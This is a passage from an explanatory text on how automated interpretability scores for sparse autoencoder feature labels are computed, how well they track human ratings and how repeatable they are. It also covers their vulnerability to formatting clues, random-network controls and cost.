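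*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes a second, stricter test that Bills and colleagues considered. Researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the network runs, and measure how much the network's output changes. This shows whether the label captures the activity that the network uses, but it takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation.

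### Detection: picking out texts

Simulation is slow and takes a lot of compute, which limits how many texts researchers can use for each feature. Detection is an easier task, in which the scorer reads a label and several short texts and says whether it expects the feature to fire anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues show it five shuffled texts at a time.

EleutherAI used 50 texts that activate the feature and 20 random texts that do not. A scorer that answered yes every time would be right for 50 of the 70, an accuracy of 71%, without using the label at all. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem:

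balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

Answering yes every time now scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Suppose a test of feature 7,012 uses 20 texts that activate the feature and 10 that don't. The activating texts follow the feature's usual proportions: 12 with pound signs, 4 with euro signs, 3 with yen signs and 1 with "rupees". In the "random" columns below, none of the 10 inactive texts is related to money. In the "near misses" columns, four of them are about wages or loans but contain no currency symbol, and one is about the € key. The scorer applies each label literally and counts the € key as related to money.

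| Label | Activating texts accepted | Random texts rejected | Balanced accuracy | Texts rejected with near misses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pound signs" | 12 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 80% | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| "currency symbols" | 19 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 97.5% | 9 of 10 | 92.5% |
| "anything to do with money" | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 5 of 10 | 75% |

The worst label gets a perfect score when the inactive texts are random, but the lowest score when they are near misses. Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of activating and inactive texts, but not for inactive texts that are too easy to reject. Researchers have to look for near misses, and Paulo and colleagues suggest taking them from texts that activate a similar feature.

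EleutherAI also had a model write ten new texts from each of 300 labels. For many labels, none of the texts activated the feature. These labels may have left out some necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

Detection also doesn't test whether a label identifies the right token, so a label that correctly describes the topic of a text gets a full score even if it is wrong about which token the feature fires on.

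### Fuzzing and embedding scores

Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. The marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires in some texts, and random tokens in others. EleutherAI originally used only texts that activate the feature, and marked the wrong tokens in two out of every seven. In the version on Neuronpedia, the wrongly marked tokens are in texts where the feature is inactive.

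For feature 7,012, the scorer should accept "£" in the sentence about rent and reject "month". The label "anything to do with money" passes this test too, because a random token is rarely about money. A label can also describe the right tokens but be too vague about when the feature fires on them. Paulo and colleagues found this with a feature that fires mostly on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the marked verbs, but the label was little help in picking out the texts where the feature fires, because nearly every text contains a verb like that.

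EleutherAI also reported that its scorer was bad at recognising when the wrong tokens had been marked in a text, even though those tokens were chosen at random. A scorer that accepts nearly everything gives good and bad labels similar scores.

Embedding scoring uses similarity in meaning instead of a model's judgement. A small model turns the label and each text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A program then ranks the texts by how close they are to the label. The score is the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. This method takes very little compute, but each list represents a whole text and holds little information about any single word. One of Paulo and colleagues' features fires on "plus". Its label, which was about conjunctions, had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score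 of only 0.43, since a text containing "plus" can be about anything.

The opposite can happen when a feature's texts share a topic. A label about movement and progression had an embedding score of 0.74 but a simulation score of 0.04, because the scorer chose the wrong words.

Across 800 labels, fuzzing and simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.44 for detection and simulation. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on choosing the right tokens, but a label for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of each address activates the feature.

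### Purity: what else causes strong activations

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, start from the feature's activations and ask whether the strong ones belong only to the concept in the label. A language model rates natural texts on a three-point scale: the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. The researchers discard the texts in the middle category and rank the others by how strongly they activate the feature. Purity is the average precision of this ranking:

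purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

At step j down the ranking, pⱼ is the share of texts so far that contain the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept texts found so far. r increases only when the next text contains the concept, so if no two texts have the same activation, purity is the average of p at the points where r increases.

Suppose six texts, ordered from strongest to weakest activation, contain a pound sign, a pound sign, a euro sign, a yen sign, a pound sign and no currency sign. For the label "pound signs", the matching texts are first, second and fifth. The values of p at those positions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, so purity, their average, is 0.87. If the euro and yen texts had come first, purity would have fallen to 0.48, reflecting that a feature that fires most strongly on other currencies is a poor detector of pound signs.

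Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a predictor of the concept, so their "precision" is what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall. A narrow label lowers purity because the feature also activates strongly on some texts that don't fit the label. A broad label lowers purity only if the sample contains texts that fit the label but barely activate the feature.

The score's reliability also depends on the model that rates the texts. The researchers mostly used GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it. The two models agreed on only 45% of the texts in the middle category, which is a good reason to discard those texts.

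### How closely the scores follow human ratings

Paulo and colleagues had people rate labels for 81 features, using 700 texts in all and at least five for each feature. They don't report the number of raters. For each text, the rater chose one of four options:

1. The label is unrelated to the text.
2. It is vaguely related.
3. It is incomplete but present in the text.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

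The researchers averaged the ratings for each feature and calculated the Spearman correlation between these averages and the automated scores. This correlation depends only on the order of the features, so it is 1 if both methods rank them identically.

The last column of the table expresses each correlation as the chance that, of two random features, the one with the higher automated score also has the higher human rating. This conversion assumes that the underlying scores follow a joint normal distribution. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Surprisal measures how much the label helps a language model predict the text.

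| Test | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 62% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 61% |

With 81 features, the 95% confidence interval for fuzzing is about 0.55 to 0.79, and fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. Its lead over the two lowest scores is much larger.

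With a correlation of 0.69, a fuzzing score only loosely predicts how people would rate a single feature's label. Under the same assumption, a label that scores higher than 90% of the others on fuzzing could plausibly rank anywhere from about the 32nd to the 99th percentile in human ratings, and it has about a one-in-ten chance of falling in the lower half. Someone who relies on one label should therefore read the examples as well as the score.

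Average scores are much more dependable than scores for single features, because the errors partly cancel out. Suppose people would rate the labels of one dictionary half a standard deviation higher than those of another. If researchers picked one feature from each dictionary, fuzzing would put the two in the right order only about 60% of the time. With 100 features from each, the averages would be in the right order about 99% of the time. The comparison works only if the scorer makes the same kinds of mistake for both dictionaries. If one dictionary has many specific features, for which broad labels get undeservedly high scores, averaging more features won't remove the error.

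The correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are, since adding 20 points to every fuzzing score would leave it unchanged. An average score of 0.76 therefore doesn't mean that 76% of labels are correct or that people would approve of them. To find out what share of labels people would accept at a given score, researchers would need human judgements of labels with that score.

Like most human checks, these ratings mainly reflect recall, because all four options describe how well a label fits a text, not where else it would apply. The study is therefore stronger evidence that automated scores track people's judgments of recall than that they detect overly broad labels.

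### A bad label or a bad feature

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a clear pattern or that there was no clear pattern to find. Most of the neuron explanations from 2023 scored poorly, as OpenAI acknowledged. In one layer, where neurons averaged 0.147 on a mix of top and random texts, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, those directions averaged 0.718. The search adjusted the directions to raise the score, which probably inflated it, but the models could clearly do much better than 0.147 when the target was easier to describe. This suggests that many neurons scored poorly probably because they were hard to describe.

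FADE tries to separate the two causes for each feature by combining purity with three other measures.

| Measure | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The feature's activations on texts that a model writes from the label, and on random natural texts |
| Responsiveness | Its activations on natural texts that contain the concept, and on natural texts that do not |
| Purity | The concept texts' places in a ranking by activation |
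| Faithfulness | How often the network writes about the concept when the researchers change the feature's activation, and when they set it to zero |

To score clarity and responsiveness, a program compares each concept text with each of the other texts and finds the share q of pairs in which the concept text activates the feature more. The score is |2q − 1|, so it is zero when q is one half. Faithfulness is the largest increase in the share of outputs about the concept, divided by the largest increase possible. If the share rises from 10% to 55%, faithfulness is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

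One feature in Puri and colleagues' paper fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". A model given this label writes texts about belts in general, which don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high, which suggests a good feature with a vague label. Another feature has a label that captures its main concept, but it also fires strongly on unrelated things, so its purity is low. Puri and colleagues attribute the low purity to the feature itself.

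These patterns are only clues, since a narrow label can also cause low purity. A more direct check is to write a new label for the same feature and see whether the scores improve. Puri and colleagues did this for a random sample of neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The existing labels came from a model trained to write descriptions that score well in simulation. The new labels had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity, so the old labels caused at least part of the problem. The 10% of old labels with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the full sample.

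A feature can respond to several unrelated things and still score well if its label lists them all, so FADE measures how well a label and a feature match. A low score after several attempts at a label suggests, but doesn't prove, that the problem is the feature rather than the label.

### Finding the intruder

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a feature without a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use the intruder test that Jedryszek and Crook ran on protein features, but with short texts, and with people as well as models looking for the intruder. Each trial shows four texts that activate the feature with similar strength and one intruder with random tokens marked. The feature's score is the share of trials in which the person or model finds the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

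The researchers did the human trials themselves, on 56 features from four layers of the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to score lower than people, but it ranked the features similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. In a set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69.

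This agreement is closer than any Paulo and colleagues found for a label test, partly because the people and the model did exactly the same task. The scores for single features are still rough because people did only 10 to 20 trials for most features. With 15 trials, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 24 points.

On the same 56 features, human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. When a feature does well on the intruder test but its label scores badly, the problem is probably the label. A good intruder score can't show whether the feature also fires on other texts with the same pattern, because the test never includes texts that match the pattern but don't activate the feature.

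Paulo and Belrose also used the test to check whether a feature means the same thing at every activation strength. All five texts activated the feature, but the intruder activated it at a different strength from the other four. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time. When four were weak and one was strong, it found the strong one only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because it tends to reject whichever text looks least clear. The 51% result still shows that strong and weak activations often look different, so a label written for one may not fit the other.

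## Whether automated scores are repeatable and measure the label

Suppose an automated test gives the label "currency symbols" a score of 0.80. Researchers first need to check whether the score stays roughly the same with other example texts or a slightly different wording of the label. If a second run gives 0.55, neither score is much use. If the score repeats, they still need to check whether it depends on the label, because a scorer might be able to produce the right answers from something else in the test.

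### The intraclass correlation

To measure repeatability, researchers score the same features several times and split the variation in the scores into two parts. One part is the difference between features, and the other is the difference between repeated scores of the same feature. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the first part as a share of the total:

ICC = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature))

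If features differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated scores of one feature vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.80. If the repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20. By a common convention, ICC values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

The ICC depends on the mix of features, as Cohen's kappa does. When all the features are about equally easy to describe, even a little noise makes the ICC low. Estimates can also be slightly negative, although a share of variance can't be. This happens when repeated scores for one feature differ more than scores for different features do.

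### Redrawing the examples

Van der Ben and colleagues estimated the ICC for four tests on dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 100 to 267 features in each condition. They used the same scorer, Gemini Flash, throughout and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Examples:** They drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly, wrote a label from them and scored it. They did this five times for each feature.
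- **Text source:** They took the examples from a mixed collection like the one used to train the dictionaries, from another web collection, from Wikipedia or from computer code.
- **Explainer:** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- **Wording:** Gemini Flash rephrased each label three times without changing its meaning.

The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

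| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text source | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when a label is reworded, which is desirable, but scores on every test change a lot when the examples are redrawn. Van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable test overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because its scores change even when only the wording does.

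A low ICC across text sources may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves, for example in Wikipedia articles and in code. But scores were also unstable between the two general web collections, where this explanation is much less convincing.

Scores can vary even when the label barely changes, so comparing labels is not enough to detect unstable scores. For one Pythia feature, all five redraws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations. The simulation scores of those five labels ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the labels were so similar, the researchers attribute the variation in simulation scores to the texts used to test the labels.

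### Steady averages and unsteady rankings

Across the five redraws for Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 and the average fuzzing score between 0.53 and 0.54. But the ten highest-scoring features changed almost completely from one redraw to the next, so stable averages are not enough to show that the tests are repeatable.

To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues divided the number of features that appear in both top tens by the number that appear in at least one. They then divided the result by the value expected from chance, so a ratio of 1 means that the lists overlap as much as random ones would. Two random sets of ten from 239 features share 0.4 features on average. For redrawn examples on Pythia-160M, the ratio was 0.8 for simulation, 1.7 for purity and 2.1 for detection, which all mean less than one shared feature in ten. Fuzzing had a higher ratio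 of 6.2, or about two shared features. When only the wording changed, the top tens for detection shared about nine features.

The average simulation and purity scores varied, although the paper describes average scores as stable in most conditions. Here are the average simulation scores from its appendix.

| Redraw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
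| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

If each feature's score varied independently, the average over 239 features would typically move by only about 0.02. Something must have shifted all the scores together. The two columns are also almost the same, despite the different models and features. Perhaps the software drew examples in the same pattern for every feature in a redraw, but the paper doesn't explain this.

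If every feature's score shifts by the same amount, this form of the ICC falls, even though the same features still score best. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation and purity to 0.12 at most, so the scores of individual features would still hardly repeat.

The short tests probably caused some of the instability. Detection used ten texts that activate the feature and ten random ones, so changing the verdict on one text moved the score by 0.05. Within a redraw, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was also about 0.05, so a single verdict could easily change a feature's rank. The paper describes simulation as predicting an activation for every token, but its printed instructions call for one number per text. If the researchers used these instructions, each simulation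 score is a correlation over very few numbers. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 200 texts, which should give more repeatable scores, but van der Ben and colleagues did not test this by varying the number of texts.

### Comparing dictionaries and losing features

Unstable scores also make it hard to compare dictionaries. Van der Ben and colleagues scored three types of dictionary and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the type and how much from the examples, text source, explainer and wording. The type accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of test and model, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus-8B. Two of the types differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation for Pythia-160M, but by only 0.01 on fuzzing. One paper may therefore report a higher average score than another because it used different texts.

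The researchers suggest checking the stability of such scores before interpreting them. A team scores the same features several times, by default with newly drawn examples, and calculates the ICC and the overlap of the top features. An ICC below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable, and a list of top features that overlaps less than twice as much as expected by chance is unlikely to replicate. Passing both thresholds doesn't show the scores are valid. The researchers also recommend reporting the text source, the number of examples and how they were chosen, the number of redraws, the explainer version and at least one measure of stability.

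Requiring a minimum number of examples per feature might make scores steadier, but it would exclude many features. Of 264 Apertus-8B features that fired on at least one text in some source, only 130 had ten activating texts, so a ten-example rule would remove 51% of them. For Pythia-160M it would remove 45%. The features that remain fire more often than the ones it removes. Van der Ben and colleagues kept features with fewer than ten examples, so some of their labels are based on very little evidence.

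Their results come from one layer of each model, one scorer and two explainers, both small commercial models. The researchers didn't test every combination of conditions, so they call the shares of variation approximate. Other procedures may well be more stable, and a team can test its own procedure by running the same check.

### What happens to the top scorers

When scores have low repeatability, a feature may score high because its label is good or because of which texts happened to be used in the test. People who pick the highest-scoring features therefore tend to pick ones that benefited from chance, and those features' scores will tend to fall on a second test with different texts.

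Let a feature's score be the sum of a stable part, which is the average it would get over many repeats, and a random error that is unrelated to it. The best linear prediction of the stable part from a single score is

expected stable score = average + ICC × (observed score − average)

The ICC appears here because it equals the covariance between the stable part and the observed score, divided by the variance of the observed score. This covariance equals the variance between features, since the error is unrelated to the stable part.

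Suppose the average score in a dictionary is 0.60, the ICC is 0.4, and a team selects features that score 0.80. These features scored 0.20 above average, but if the team tests them again on new texts, they will probably average only 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 above it, or about 0.68. The same calculation for other values gives the following.

| ICC | Apparent lead over the average | Expected lead in a new test | Expected new score |
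|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

An ICC of 0.4 is optimistic by the standards of the study above, where the highest value for redrawn examples was 0.35.

Unlike selection bias, this inflation makes even the chosen features' scores too high. A random sample avoids this because its features aren't chosen by score.

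The simplest remedy is to choose features with one set of texts and report their scores on another. A team can also average several scores for each feature before choosing. The ICC of an average of k scores with independent errors is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Averaging five scores with a single-score ICC of 0.4 gives an ICC of 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77. An apparent lead of 0.20 would then shrink to about 0.15, instead of 0.08 with a single score. Averaging reduces only errors that vary between runs. If every run rewards broad labels or contains the same clue to the right answers, that error stays in the average in full.

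### High scores without reading the label

A repeatable score is valid only if it depends on whether the label fits the feature. One way to test this is to shuffle the labels, so that each feature is scored with a label written for a different feature. If scores stay high, something other than the label must be producing them.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for clues that make labels unnecessary. It used fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features from one dictionary for GPT-2 Small. For each feature, the scorer had judged the marked tokens in 20 texts that activate the feature and 5 that don't.

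Neuronpedia cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. An example for feature 7,012, the hypothetical currency feature, would have eight tokens, then "£", then eight more. The software marks the strongest activation, which was on the centre token in 91% of the activating texts. In non-activating texts, it marks tokens at arbitrary positions that rarely include the centre.

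A rule can therefore answer "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without using the label or the text. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. A second rule, which used only the number of marked tokens, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, because the software marks 3.6 tokens on average in texts where the feature is inactive and 1.9 in texts where it is active.

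Chen gives a general limit for rules like these, which read only the marks. Their balanced accuracy can't exceed ½(1 + D), where D is the largest difference, over all sets of mark patterns, between the shares of active and inactive texts whose pattern is in the set. If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of text, D is zero and no such rule can beat guessing. Software could make the distributions match by copying the mark positions for each inactive text from a random active one, but Chen did not build or test a set of texts marked this way.

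Other software has similar problems. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring program always marks the same position in inactive texts, and a rule that checks that position reached 0.978. OpenAI's 2023 data for simulation lists each neuron's five most activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five texts and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see that order, so it could not have used this clue.

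### Did the scorers use the clue?

The 0.979 figure depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the program's code, because Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked. Chen had to infer which version of the code had produced the original marks. If the program had instead chosen the positions in inactive texts completely at random, the centre rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the language models on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could be due to chance. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on those positions.

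A rule can beat the scorers without the scorers having used it. If they had followed the centre clue consistently, they would have scored about 0.98 instead of 0.84. Chen looked at the few cases where the clue pointed to the wrong answer, using the first 50 features in the dictionary and three scorers. The scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 active texts with an unmarked centre, and each correctly rejected all 5 inactive texts with a marked centre. This suggests that they mostly ignored the clue, but 16 texts are too few to be sure. Features on which the counting rule did well also tended to get higher scores from the language models, so the models may have made some use of the number of marks.

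A clue can raise scores without changing which features score highest. To test whether it changed the ranking, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev did the simulation task for 49 features, once on Neuronpedia's centred texts and once on longer texts cut at random positions. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two rankings correlated at 0.73. This result did not meet the criterion, set in advance, for concluding that the clue had reordered the features. But the criterion was not very sensitive. In trials with artificial scores, it consistently detected reordering only when the clue had a weight of at least 0.7 and the real signal had the rest. The two sets of texts also differed in length and in their share of inactive texts, which may explain part of the drop in scores.

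The test on randomly cut texts is also good evidence that labels contain real information. When the labels were shuffled, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and the score of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The best rule that always predicts activity at the same position scored 0.015. Chen proposes that researchers report the best such rule's score next to every label's score, and treat a label's score as evidence about the label only if it beats the rule's and drops when the labels are shuffled.

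A label can pass the shuffling test even if it is imprecise. "Anything to do with money" is far too broad for feature 7,012, but it would pass because it predicts the feature much better than a label about birds does.

The clues may matter more for specially trained scorers. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features with labels, and an identical model trained without labels scored 0.438, so the model could learn most of the task from the training data without using labels.

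### Good labels for features of a random network

Scores can depend on the labels and still mislead readers about what a neural network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which can't write sensible text. They sampled 100 features at random from each dictionary, had Llama 3.1 70B label them and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

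For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, so the similarity doesn't hold for every model.

As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token given to the trained model with fresh random numbers, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. Labels for the resulting features scored close to chance. The test therefore doesn't give high scores to everything, and the random networks must contain something that a label can describe.

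That something is probably the text itself. A random network with fixed token representations produces similar activations for every "£", although the surrounding words also have some influence. A dictionary trained on these activations can learn a feature that fires on "£" and almost nothing else. The label "pound signs" would then be correct and should score highly.

The high score is justified in this case because the label describes the feature well, even though the feature is trivial. It doesn't show that the network had learned a concept of currency. Heap and colleagues similarly note that dictionaries may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs, but they don't claim that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several other researchers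 accepted the results but thought the labelling software partly explained them.

To measure how simple the features are, Heap and colleagues looked at how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p is each token's share of the total activation in the feature's strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A feature that fires only on "£" has an entropy of zero. If feature 7,012 had 60% of its activation on "£", 20% on "€", 15% on "¥" and 5% on "rupees", its entropy would be about 1.5 bits. Features in random networks tended to have lower entropy than features in trained networks. Entropy also rose in the later layers of trained networks, where one would expect more abstract features, but it did not rise in the later layers of random networks.

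Entropy is only a rough guide, because a feature that fires on a jumble of unrelated tokens also has high entropy. Reporting it beside the average score is still useful, because if most features in a labelled sample fire on a single token, a high success rate is unsurprising and gives little indication of how well the same procedure labels features for deception or legal reasoning.

### Dictionaries with random parts

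Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made part of the dictionary random instead. A dictionary has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. The researchers trained three restricted versions for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- **Frozen decoder:** The directions are random and never change, but the dictionary still learns when each feature should fire.
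- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions start out random and can move only a limited distance.
- **Frozen encoder:** The pattern that makes each feature fire is random, and the dictionary learns only the firing threshold and the directions.

In the researchers' main comparison, the restricted dictionaries had an automated interpretability score of 0.87, and the fully trained ones had a score of 0.90. The researchers conclude that current scores aren't enough to establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

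The researchers repeated the study's other measurements with three random starting points, but the interpretability scores come from a single run. Given how much such scores can vary, a gap of 0.03 in one run is weak evidence either way about whether full training helps.

The soft-frozen version, which matched the original most closely, is also less random than its name suggests. Training can change each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at or above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction at this limit can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the dictionary can still learn a lot within this limit.

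A label describes when a feature fires, which the versions with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder learn from data, so their features can have accurate labels even if their directions are largely random. The frozen encoder is a harder test, but random patterns can also look meaningful, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with random directions in BERT.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of dictionary with 3,200 features each. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. These artificial features had no meaning to label, but a real dictionary with the same problem could have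 many features that don't correspond to anything the network uses as a unit. The labels for those features could still be entirely correct about when they fire and score highly on an automated test.

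## Methods that lower the cost of labelling and checking

Writing labels is cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their explainer, which reads 40 examples of 32 tokens for each feature, could label a million features for $200. (At the Llama price used for their other estimates, the examples alone would cost over $400, so they probably assumed a cheaper model for this one.) Testing the labels costs far more, and paying people to check them costs even more, so most attempts to save money focus on checking.

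### Cheaper automated tests

The price of an automated test depends almost entirely on how much text the scorer has to read and write:

cost = features × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Paulo and colleagues counted the tokens needed to test one label on 100 texts and calculated the cost for 100,000 features. They included two versions of simulation. In the token-by-token version, the scorer writes out a prediction for every token. In the all-at-once version, the scorer writes almost nothing, because a program reads the predictions from the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its prompt.

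| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |

Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 tokens per feature and a much smaller model, which brings the cost down to about $50.

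The token counts will stay useful longer than the dollar amounts. The Claude column corresponds to $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and anyone can put a newer model's prices into the formula.

Fuzzing and detection cost about a thirtieth as much as token-by-token simulation with Llama, and less than a fifth as much as all-at-once simulation. All-at-once simulation isn't available for most leading commercial models because their providers don't reveal the required probabilities. The estimates don't include savings from caching, which lets a provider reuse its work on text that many prompts share. If cached tokens were free, all-at-once simulation with Llama would cost only about three times as much as fuzzing.

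Switching from simulation to fuzzing doesn't seem to reduce agreement with people, since fuzzing scores followed human ratings at least as closely. Embedding scores cost a twelfth as much as detection scores, but they followed human ratings much less closely. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to roughly separate good labels from bad, so that researchers can spend more on improving the bad ones.

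Using Llama instead of Claude as the scorer also cut the cost to about a ninth and gave similar distributions of fuzzing and detection scores. Smaller models give lower scores to the same labels, so a team can't directly compare scores from different scorers. EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes were correlated and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one set into the other.

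### The $1,300 estimate

In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring the 1.5 million features in a whole set of GPT-2 dictionaries would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The low cost estimates cover very little testing, because the post's token counts are for one label and a test on five texts. At Claude's price, labelling and testing 1.5 million features this way would cost about $8,800, close to the published estimate. With only five texts, one changed verdict moves the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points, so any single feature's score would be very rough. EleutherAI's own experiments used 70 texts per feature for detection and another 70 for fuzzing. By Paulo and colleagues' later estimates, testing 1.5 million labels with Llama on 100 texts each for detection and fuzzing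 would cost about $19,000.

The comparison with $200,000 also exaggerates the saving from the new tests. EleutherAI doesn't explain that figure, but it prices simulation with Claude at $96,000 per million features. At that price, labelling 1.5 million features and testing them by simulation would cost about $149,000, or 17 times as much as labelling them and testing them by detection with the same model. The $96,000 also seems too high, because EleutherAI appears to have priced some of the scorer's input at the higher rate for output. Correcting this lowers the ratio from 17 to about 14. The rest of the advertised 150-fold saving comes mainly from comparing a cheap model with an expensive one.

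### Features that need less work

Some features are so simple that a program can label them. EleutherAI looked for features with at most 20 distinct tokens in the top 80% of their activations. To check whether the surrounding text mattered, the researchers put each token among 19 random ones and measured how often the feature still fired. If the feature nearly always fires, the list of tokens is an adequate label.

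In a sample of 1,000 features from GPT-2, the earlier layers had a substantial share of single-token features. EleutherAI didn't estimate how much money the shortcut would save. A team that used it would also have to keep the other features in its sample, since single-token features alone would make the dictionary look far easier to label than it is.

Another option is to concentrate on the features that contribute most to the activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 features. In the median dictionary, the ten features that fire most often accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and the top 30 accounted for 13%. A person could label 30 features in an afternoon. But Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to the activity tended to be less interpretable than others and to overlap more,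 so their labels would be a poor guide to the rest of the dictionary.

### Choosing the inputs that people rate

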